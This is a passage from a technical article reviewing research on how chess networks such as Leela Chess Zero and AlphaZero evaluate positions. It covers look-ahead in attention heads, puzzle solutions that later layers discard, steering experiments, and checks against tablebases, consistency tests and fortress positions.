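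A large share would show that the value head depends on the concept, or on something stored in the same direction. It wouldn't show whether the value head estimates the expected result or adds up concepts with fixed weights. To test that, researchers could make the same edit in positions where the concept should matter and in positions where it shouldn't. Suppose adding a pawn's worth of material raises the value from 0 to 0.2 in a level middlegame. In an endgame where an extra pawn cannot win, the same edit should again raise the value from 0 to 0.2 if the value head computes a fixed sum, but should leave it near 0 if the value head estimates the result.

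The choice of layer affects this comparison. After an edit at the end of the main network, only the few layers of the value head can still combine material with the rest of the position. A network that combined them earlier might respond to the late edit as if it were adding fixed weights. Researchers should therefore edit at several depths and compare the results with the effect of adding the pawn to the board, as in Lin and colleagues' test with the pawn on g2.

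A small share would be harder to interpret because several layers can hold copies of the same information, as with the bishop on d3. Editing only one copy may barely change the value, so researchers would have to edit all the copies they can find before concluding that the value head doesn't use the concept.

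## Calculation inside the network, and correct answers it discards

A weighted sum of features scores a winning sacrifice as a mistake until the gain appears on the board. Leela's network still finds many such sacrifices in a single pass, without search. Either it recognises the kind of position in which they work, or it calculates what will follow. If it calculates, its judgement depends partly on a forecast of particular moves, which a list of the current position's features would omit.

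### Where the next move will land

Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such forecasts in puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. Out of 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that the main network could solve and a smaller Leela network could not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4.

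If the network computes this line, information about the rook's arrival on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as moving or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then patched one square in one layer of the original board's computation, replacing its activations with those from the changed board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

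In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the winning move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The information also has to reach the winning move's landing square. Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight that links the follow-up's landing square to the winning move's landing square is often large. Setting this weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a 50% probability into 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much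 smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found that 78 of the 360 heads connect squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could calculate what the rook would attack from its new square. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

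They also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up lands. It compares each square y with the square t where the winning move lands:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

Here h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares, and training sets the matrices U and V. After layer 12, the probe gave the correct square the highest score 92% of the time. This probe is more flexible than a weighted sum, so some of its success could come from the probe itself. However, the same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

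The June 2024 preprint of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* covers only the policy head. The NeurIPS version adds that the results also hold for the value head, probably because both heads draw on the same layers. So in these puzzles, Leela's evaluation depends partly on information about where a later move will land. Most other intervention studies measured only moves. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to judge without calculation, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

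### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most where the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved. Where the winning move, the reply and the follow-up land on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Filtering had raised the share of puzzles where the reply lands on the same square as the winning move from 47% to 83%, so the earlier averages mostly describe sacrifices and exchanges.

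Cruz also extended the tests to longer lines. The same head can carry information back from the player's third move, and patching that move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes for the fourth move had low accuracy but still did better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz's phrase "seven moves ahead" counts both sides' moves. A second head in layer 12 was more active in lines that do not end in checkmate.

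Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela splits its probability about equally between two good lines. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. One would expect this if the network compares the two lines by their consequences.

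However, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes could partly decode those squares. A procedure that plays through a line of moves should depend on the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

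Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, along with a long list of exceptions. The square h4 would matter to that pattern too, so patching it would have the same effect. Unfamiliar positions could help distinguish the two explanations. If researchers removed one type of mating attack from the training data, a network that computes consequences might still find it, while one that relies on learned patterns would not. The reuse of the same head for second and third moves is some evidence for a general procedure.

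### Reading a move after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that even when Leela computes the right move, it often does not play it. They published the first version in August 2025 and a much longer revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in November 2026.

The researchers use the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped early. Each layer adds its contributions to the activations it receives and then rescales the result. To read the policy after layer 6, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps, and feed the result to the ordinary policy head.

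Early activations might be in a form that the policy head cannot use, in which case the readout would be meaningless. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play each other. The policy read directly from the encoded input was rated 351. Ratings rose to 1030 after layer 8, 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, whose 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14. The readout is therefore meaningful, although it may understate what the early layers contain.

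### Solutions that appear and then vanish

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probabilities of this move and the quiet queen move the full network prefers.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
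| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

After queen to c8, Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns behind. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles, meaning that the winning move is the network's top choice after some layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 puzzles that meet this condition and in which the network also gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution once the position arises. Four other Leela networks also lose solutions this way.

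A correct move in a middle layer does not prove that the network calculated anything. In the example, the queen capture already ranks first after layer 0, when almost no computation has taken place. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a simple bias towards such moves would produce many right answers by accident.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore needed evidence of look-ahead, so they repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles usable for patching, patching the follow-up move's landing square had a larger effect than patching 95% of randomly chosen squares. Probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

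The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the single connection in head 12 of layer 12 displaced the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut the head's other 4,095 connections. When they also cut a similar connection in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. So in a large minority of these puzzles, the network had computed an answer that it later discarded. In the others, the winning move may have ranked first for simpler reasons.

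### The late turn from attack to safety

To find out what displaces the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts the policy favours after each layer. For a position s and a Stockfish 8 term c, they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability of move m after that layer and s_m is the position it leads to. Suppose one move raises king safety by 40 and another lowers it by 20. A policy that gives them probabilities of 25% and 75% has a Δc of −5, and one that reverses the probabilities has a Δc of +25.

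The researchers averaged this over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the last few layers, the policy shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. In forgotten puzzles, a quiet move replaces the solution 68.3% of the time.

Because this measure uses move probabilities, it avoids the problem that a probe may detect a concept the network doesn't use. But it counts only a move's immediate effect, so a sacrifice that exposes the king for one turn and then wins the game counts as unsafe. The Stockfish terms are also stand-ins, since nobody knows how Leela itself represents safety.

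### Steering against caution

The late shift and the lost solutions could still have separate causes, so Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's preference for safety directly. They added a fixed vector to the activations h of one layer:

h′ = h + α · n · g / ‖g‖

The vector g is the average gradient of the full network's Δc, so it points in the direction in activation space that raises the preference for concept c fastest. The number n is the average length of the layer's activations, and α sets the strength, from −1.5 to 1.5. The researchers calculated g from ordinary game positions, not puzzles, and added the same vector to all 64 squares.

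On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the unchanged network solved 88.6%. The best intervention made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 at layer 13, and raised the solve rate to 92.4%. To avoid tuning and testing on the same puzzles, the researchers chose the strength on a random half and measured the result on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The gain from this safety direction was well above the gains from 50 random directions put through the same procedure. Reducing the network's emphasis on each of the four safety terms improved puzzle solving.

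The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it. This is the strongest evidence that caution displaces the solutions.

Results on the general set were more mixed. Steering let the network solve 519 puzzles it had missed, but made it miss 129 it had solved before. With steering, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those where the right move had not been on top after any layer. These percentages imply roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 of the other kind, so nearly half of the gains came from puzzles where the readout had detected no earlier correct answer to restore. Some of the improvement must therefore come from a general push towards forcing moves, which tend to work in puzzles but are often bad in ordinary games.

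Sandmann and colleagues tested a related concern, that the safety terms only stand for types of move such as captures and checks. Concepts that better separated these moves from quiet ones tended to steer better (rank correlation 0.45). But three of the four safety terms steered clearly better than this trend predicted, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the trend.

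Another result points more specifically to the last layer. Steering as early as layer 2 brought the solve rate to 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, the winning move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering evidently works mainly by weakening the late correction and hardly improves the calculation before it. The last layer's feed-forward network, which processes each square separately, appears to play the largest part in that correction, but Sandmann and colleagues have no precise account of how Leela implements its preference for safety. All the patching and steering results come from a single network.

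### What training would have rewarded

Leela's policy head is trained to match the search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search also favoured cautious moves in these positions, the final layer's preference for them would simply be a result of its training. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings that had produced the network's training data.

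The winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, and 93.1% of all visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the right move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy after layer 13 was closer to that target than the full network's policy was.

The positions most likely never came up, which helps explain why the habit survives. The final layer is useful in general. It adds about 600 rating points, and in puzzles that the full network solves, the policy after layer 13 ranks the winning move first only 76.7% of the time. The network appears to have learned a preference for safe moves, which search would also choose in most positions, and to apply it in the rare positions where search would choose differently. Such positions are more common in puzzles, which come from moments when only one move wins, often a sacrifice. The forgotten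 puzzles therefore do not show how often caution leads Leela to a wrong move in normal play.

An intervention can prove that a network uses a concept without showing that the concept is the network's objective. The policy head is trained to match the search's choice, but its last layers show a preference for safety that works against that target in these puzzles. A researcher who tried to infer the objective from those layers would find this preference, and steering would confirm that it influences the moves. They might then wrongly conclude that the network aims at safety.

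### The value head before and after the move

The value head did better when the researchers compared the positions that different moves lead to, favouring the position after the winning move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen capture and 99.8% after it. A formula dominated by material would often rate the position after the winning move lower, since many of these moves give up material.

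But the value head hadn't found the win in advance, as its average outputs show.

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Before the move, then, the two heads are wrong together. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low win probability with the Bellman equation, which says that a position's value under a given way of playing is the average of the values after each move, weighted by how often the player chooses it:

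V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s_m)

The full network's policy assigns the winning move an average probability of only 16.9%. With that policy as π, the equation predicts a win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The value head's output is thus about right for a player who follows the raw policy and usually misses the win.

However, Leela's training games were played with search. If the winning move is played with 93.1% probability, matching its share of the search's visits, that move alone contributes about 70 percentage points (0.931 × 75.6%) to the chance of winning. The value head was trained to predict the results of such games, and by that standard it seriously underrates these positions. Its estimates are much closer to the expected result after the winning move has been played.

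The complete program benefits from this, because its search evaluates the positions that follow each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could examine, using the policy from either the final layer or the layer before it.

| Positions examined | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
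| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, since the full network's top move is wrong in every forgotten puzzle. With enough search, the engine finds nearly all the winning moves, so the network's bias toward safe moves mainly slows the engine down. In most of the 49 puzzles where even the training search missed the win, the value head had rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

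## Checking the evaluation against solved endgames

Search finds most of the winning moves that Leela's policy head discards, but it relies on the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches. Checking the value head requires positions whose true result is known from another source. Chess has hundreds of trillions of these, because computers have solved the endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

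### Working backwards from checkmate

Databases of solved endings are called tablebases. A program builds one by retrograde analysis, which runs the game in reverse. For king and queen against king, it lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with either side to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move. It then goes through the list repeatedly, applying two rules:

- A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
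- A position is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

Each pass finds wins and losses one half-move further from mate. Once a pass finds nothing new, the remaining positions are draws. A capture or promotion leads to an ending with different pieces, so the program must solve that ending first. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) counts 144,508 positions for king and queen against king. The longest forced mate takes 10 moves, or 16 with a rook in place of the queen.

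Lichess announced in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* that its tablebases covered all seven-piece endings. It has since added the eight-piece endings in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, which make up about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice. Go has nothing similar because its positions don't get simpler as the game goes on. However, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe specially built Go endings that mathematicians can solve exactly in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*.

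A tablebase result translates directly to the value head's scale, as +1, 0 or −1.

### How +0.6 can be a good forecast of a drawn ending

Suppose White is a pawn up in an ending that the tablebase gives as a draw. Black needs a long series of accurate moves to hold the draw, and in 100 self-play games from this position White wins 60 and draws 40. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0, the average result is 0.6. If the value head outputs 0.6, its average squared error over these games is 0.24. If it outputs the tablebase's answer, 0, the error is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the value head away from the correct value.

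A value of 0.6 is calibrated here, meaning that it matches the average result of the games it forecasts. As a statement about perfect play it is false, because White can't force a win. To keep these two standards apart, let v be the value head's output, r the average self-play result and t the tablebase result:

v − t = (v − r) + (r − t)

The players' mistakes account for r − t, and v − r is the value head's own error. In the example, r − t is 0.6 and v − r is 0. If the games had averaged only 0.1, the value head's error would be 0.5 for the same output. Sandmann and colleagues likewise describe Leela's value head as approximating the value under self-play, not an objective assessment. Games resigned too early can widen the gap.

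*TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes a Leela training run in which the server corrected game results. Whenever a capture or pawn move led to a position with five or fewer pieces, the server looked up that position's true result and assigned it to the positions leading up to it. This corrects for mistakes made after the five-piece position is reached, but not for those made before. If White throws away a win and then exchanges into a drawn five-piece ending, the positions from before the mistake also count as draws.

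The choice of training positions also affects evaluations. In *Leela endgame training?*, Kappe reports that a network trained only on endgames used to evaluate drawn endings at about 2.5 (presumably in pawns). The fifty-move rule allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Kappe changed a tenth of the starting positions so that this count began at a random number, and the evaluations of drawn endings fell to about 0.2, although the objective was still to win.

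Showing that a network tracks material instead of winning requires looking at the direction of v − r, because a wrong value for a drawn ending is not enough. If the network used material as a proxy for winning, the value head would overrate the side with more material in drawn endings and underrate a side that wins despite having less. Among positions with the same average self-play result, v would rise with material. A network that hadn't learned these endings should make errors in both directions. How often a position appears in training is less useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because training would correct either kind of error in positions that come up often.

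### Leela in endings with three to five pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine kinds of three- and four-piece ending, using every position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a mistake when Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not when it only delayed a win.

They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since its random start and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best of the run up to May 2021. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis with the same title, adds a difficult five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, using a random 1% of its positions. The counts give these error rates:

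| Endings | Positions | Weak policy | Weak, 400 search steps | Strong policy | Strong, 400 steps | Strong, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 1.05% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20,633,233 | 9.99% | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces | 830,716 | – | – | 1.86% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Both training and search bring Leela much closer to perfect play. In the five-piece ending, drawn positions were harder than won ones. The policy head alone made mistakes in 5.2% of drawn positions and 1.1% of won ones.

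Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of half-moves to mate to see where the mistakes occur. For drawn positions, they used the longest mate that could follow a losing move. The policy head made more mistakes at distances where the tablebase has few positions, even when the mate was close. This suggests that the network saw too few such positions in training, but a distance that is rare in the tablebase may not be rare in self-play, and they left counting the training positions to future work.

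These figures describe moves, so they test the value head only indirectly. Haque explains that with more search, the choice of move depends more on the average of the value head's outputs further down the tree. A mistake that remains after 1,600 search steps therefore usually means the value head misjudges many of the positions that follow. In the four-piece endings, 89 such mistakes remained among more than 20 million positions.

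Haque and colleagues used a tablebase that measures distance to mate, and the longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 half-moves. Under the fifty-move rule, some very long wins could be draws in real games, including those Leela learned from.

### Positions where the value head misled search

Haque and colleagues also published the value head's outputs for some individual positions. In each position below, one move wins and another only draws, so under perfect play the values should be 1 and 0.

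| Ending | Value after the winning move | Value after the drawing move | Search steps before Leela chose a winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 0.35 | 0.01 | A few |
| Queen against queen | 0.27 | 0.28 | Between 400 and 800 |
| Pawn against pawn | 0.11 | 0.15 | About 2,700 |
| Pawn against rook | 0.85 | 0.91 | About 12,000 |

In the first position, the policy head rated the drawing move slightly above the correct one, and the value head quickly corrected the error. In the next two, the policy head ranked the correct move first, but search replaced it with the drawing move because the value head rated that move higher.

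None of these errors looks like a preference for material. No move in the table captures anything, so material is the same after the right move and the wrong one. In the pawn ending, the win comes after both pawns promote. White checks along the bottom row, Black's king has to step aside, and White can take the queen behind it. The value head outputs 0.99 while both queens are on the board, although a count of the pieces would give 0. Its output for the starting position, several moves earlier, doesn't reflect this win.

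The endgame with a pawn against a rook is an even clearer example. White's pawn is on the seventh rank, one step from promotion, but White is four points behind by the usual count. The value head still gives White 0.91 after a king move that allows Black to draw. If it were following material, it would have rated White too low instead. It may have learned a different shortcut, that a pawn this far advanced usually wins.

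An example from the five-piece ending fits the material explanation better. White has an extra rook, and two of the available moves win while three draw. Leela's policy head picks a winning move, but the search switches to a drawing move after 36 steps and does not settle on a winning one until about 80,000 steps. The value head evidently overrates some drawn positions where White is a rook ahead. But most positions in the sample are wins, so a forecaster that had not learned the exceptions would make the same error.

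The researchers chose these positions as case studies because they were interesting, so the positions can't show which direction is typical. Nobody played out games from them to measure r. With 800 steps of search, the number used in training, the strong network errs in only about 0.001% of four-piece positions, which suggests that r is usually close to t in those positions. But in positions as hard as these, the players may well go wrong too, and part of the value head's apparent error could be an accurate forecast of their mistakes.

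Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a side effect of giving Leela access to tablebases during play. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela may give a piece away because the resulting six-piece ending is a certain win in the tablebase. A program that valued pieces for their own sake would not do this, so the behavior is some evidence about the program as a whole. It reveals little about the value head, however, because any value head that stops short of 100% would allow search to prefer the tablebase's exact score.

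### Leela and Stockfish on won and drawn positions

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 on 17 endings, sampling 1% of the five-piece positions. They call both programs' unaided move choices "raw policies". Stockfish has no policy head, so for Stockfish the term must mean a move chosen with little or no search.

| Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
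|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Rook against rook, won | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, won | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, drawn | 0.54% | 3.44% |

Leela did better overall, especially in drawn positions, while Stockfish did better where one side had a huge material advantage. Self-play may give Leela little practice in such one-sided endings. In tests on rook against rook and three other sets of positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes with 400 search steps, and Leela kept its lead.

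The overall percentages are rough, partly because they include endings such as king and bishop against king, where no mistake is possible. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, and if they used Stockfish's strength limiter, it may have caused some of Stockfish's mistakes. They give Leela's version but not the network it used. In queen against queen, their Leela chose a wrong move in 0.96% of positions, compared with 0.15% for the strong network in the earlier study, so results for one Leela network don't carry over to another.

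In an analysis that bears on material, Sadmine and colleagues took won positions where the defender had only a king and a pawn, and checked whether the stronger side was attacking the pawn. With a rook against the pawn, their counts imply that Leela's error rate was about 0.1% when it attacked the pawn and 1.6% when it didn't. One would expect this from any sensible player, because capturing the last pawn usually wins. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern with a queen and rook against the pawn, erring about five times as often when it attacked the pawn. It may have overvalued material and taken the pawn when it should have played another move, or it may have failed to take the pawn when it should have. They don't report which moves Stockfish played.

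### Contradictions that need no tablebase

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, where concepts such as king safety and space hardly come into play. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) detected errors in the middlegame without knowing the true result by comparing Leela's evaluations of pairs of positions that must have the same result. If the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong.

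The researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For tests that rotate or reflect the board, they used 200,000 random positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction and a rotated position with pawns is not equivalent to the original. Leela searched 400 steps for each evaluation, which ranges from −1 to +1. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

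| Change that should not matter | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are severe. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White start a mating attack, and Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%. The rate for rotated boards is high partly because Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board, and partly because the random positions are unlike those in most real games.

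Whether a difference between two evaluations is a contradiction depends on what the evaluation is supposed to mean. Fluri and colleagues treat it as the expected result under optimal play, so the best move should leave it unchanged. If it instead forecasts the result of self-play, it can correctly rise after the best move, because the player might have chosen a worse one. Even different values for rotated versions of the same board could be calibrated if Leela plays one version worse than the other. A difference across a forced move is the clearest contradiction, because every game from the position before the move passes through the position after it, so the two must have the same average result however badly the players play.

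Search hides most of the inconsistency. When Leela evaluated a position without searching ahead, playing the recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of cases, about a hundred times as often as with 400 search steps. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 steps reduced failures by only a further factor of 3 to 7.

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its network and with its old hand-written formula, which was built from human concepts. With equal search, the formula was less consistent. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 6.9% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the network. When each version searched enough to match Leela's strength, the formula version contradicted itself less, but it needed to search about 50 times as many positions as the network version.

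These checks can expose errors, but they cannot identify the objective. A program that only counted material would pass the tests with rotated boards and exchanged colours, since neither changes the number of pieces. Leela's failures on rotated boards therefore show that its evaluation is not just a piece count, but it could still be one of many other proxies.

### Newer networks and newer tests

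Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, then its strongest transformer, was nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than the best network of the older type. Current networks therefore probably have lower error rates than the 2021 and 2023 studies found, but no published study appears to have tested Leela's transformers against tablebases.

Recent work has measured values against exact solutions in smaller games. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used Connect Four and Hex on a 7 by 7 board, where perfect solvers exist. They compared AlphaZero's method, which trains the value head on final results, with a method that trains it on this target:

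y(s) = the highest value of −V(s′) over all moves from s to s′

Here V is the network's current estimate for the player to move in s′, so the minus sign converts it to the other player's view. When a move ends the game, the target uses the actual result. The target uses the value of the best move even when the player makes a random one, which happened on up to 30% of turns in these training games. Both methods used the same basic network and number of training examples. The values trained on best moves were substantially closer to perfect play than those trained on results.

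One would expect this if part of AlphaZero's distance from the truth comes from r − t, the mistakes in the games it learns from, but Boige and colleagues did not measure r. AlphaZero's values may also be further from r, because single game results are a noisy target. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) likewise found that AlphaZero-style training produced strong play in Connect Four and Chomp, a game about biting pieces off a chocolate bar, but that this play remained far from the exact solution.

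Researchers could now make the same measurement for Leela by running a current transformer's value head on a large sample of tablebase positions, playing out games from each one to find r, and comparing v − r between positions with the same r but different material. Leela's separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss would help, because in a drawn ending where White is a pawn up and Black has no realistic winning chances, any sizeable probability of a White loss would be an error even for a forecast of imperfect play.

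## Fortresses and other positions where material misleads

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, but players can sometimes prove the result of a crowded position by argument. Fortresses are the most useful of these positions for testing a value head. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, describe a fortress as a position where one side has more material but can't win because the defence is impregnable. A value head that added up material and mobility with fixed weights would give the side with more material a winning score. One that estimates the expected result should stay near 0, provided the defender in self-play would hold the draw.

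### The Penrose position

The best-known example comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. White has a king on e2 and four pawns, on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black leads 33 points to 4 by the usual count, but most of its pieces are stuck in a corner.

| Black piece | Why it cannot move |
|---|---|
| King on a6 | Black's own pieces fill a5, a7, b5 and b6, and White's c6 pawn guards b7 |
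| Queen on a5 | Black's own pieces fill all five neighbouring squares |
| Rook on a4 | Black's own pieces fill a3, a5 and b4 |
| Rook on b5 | Black's own pieces fill a5, b4, b6 and c5 |
| Pawns on a7 and b6 | The king and a rook stand in front of them |
| Pawns on a3, b4 and c5 | White's pawns stand in front of them |

Black can move only the bishops, on e5, f4 and g3. All three travel on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones, so the bishops can never capture a pawn or give check. The king can always step diagonally to another light square. After fifty moves of this, White can claim a draw.

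Of White's seven legal moves, the four king moves draw and the three pawn moves lose. Two of the pawn moves capture a rook, which lets Black's other pieces out, and the third advances the c6 pawn, which then no longer guards b7. A program that chose moves by counting material would take a rook and lose. Mobility is also a poor guide, since Black has 19 legal moves to White's seven.

### Fifty-three positions and three amounts of training

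In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) built a test set of 53 positions: this position, a second Penrose position, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. A program passes if its value after search is within 0.25 of the true result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

They also trained a diversified AlphaZero, in which one network plays as ten different players. Nine of them earn an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar other player. Each player searches the position separately, and a fixed rule then picks one player's answer.

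| Program | Search per position | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, short training | 1 million simulations | 3.6% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 1 million simulations | 40.9% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations | 45.3% |
| Diversified AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations per player | 49.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 56.6% |

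The diversified version solves only two or three more positions than ordinary AlphaZero. If a position counts as solved when any of the ten players gets it right, the score rises to 54.7%.

By the published solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87%, far above every program in the table. Zahavy and colleagues chose positions that trick engines, so the scores don't measure how well the programs play ordinary positions. Fully trained AlphaZero's most common error was judging a drawn position to be won or lost, which must account for at least 22 of its roughly 29 wrong answers.

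Zahavy and colleagues then started half of the briefly trained version's self-play games from the test positions and a second set of puzzles, without giving it the solutions. Its score on the fortress set rose from 3.6% to 96.2%. It reached 100% after they also varied the half-move clock, the counter for the fifty-move rule, in the starting positions. When the counter starts high, a game in which neither side makes progress soon ends in a draw, so the network gets an early example of the true result. Kappe had seen evaluations of drawn positions move towards zero after a similar change to an endgame network.

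The network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions from its ordinary training target, but it evidently did not learn a general rule about locked positions. When trained on 36 positions chosen at random, it scored 88% on the other 17, about what always answering "draw" would achieve. When trained on everything except the main Penrose position and its variations, 17 positions in all, it got only two of those right. Fifteen of them are draws, so it had evidently not even learned a habit of answering "draw".

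White is behind in material in both Penrose positions, but the briefly trained network's raw value, before search, predicted a White win in each. Search changed the prediction to a loss for White in the first position, where White has four pawns, and corrected it to a draw in the second. A network that used material as a proxy would have made the opposite error. The charts don't seem to have a sign reversed, because the retrained network's raw values for White's losing moves correctly appear there as losses. But this evidence comes from a couple of positions and a weak network.

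### One bishop more

Zahavy and colleagues annotated each position with the evaluation from a browser version of Stockfish, which plays below full strength. In one variation, adding a single black pawn changes Stockfish's evaluation from right to wrong, and they suggest that engines misjudge positions beyond some threshold of material. All the positions below are draws with the same basic structure.

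| Black's locked-in pieces | Black's other extra pieces | Black's total points | Stockfish recognises the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
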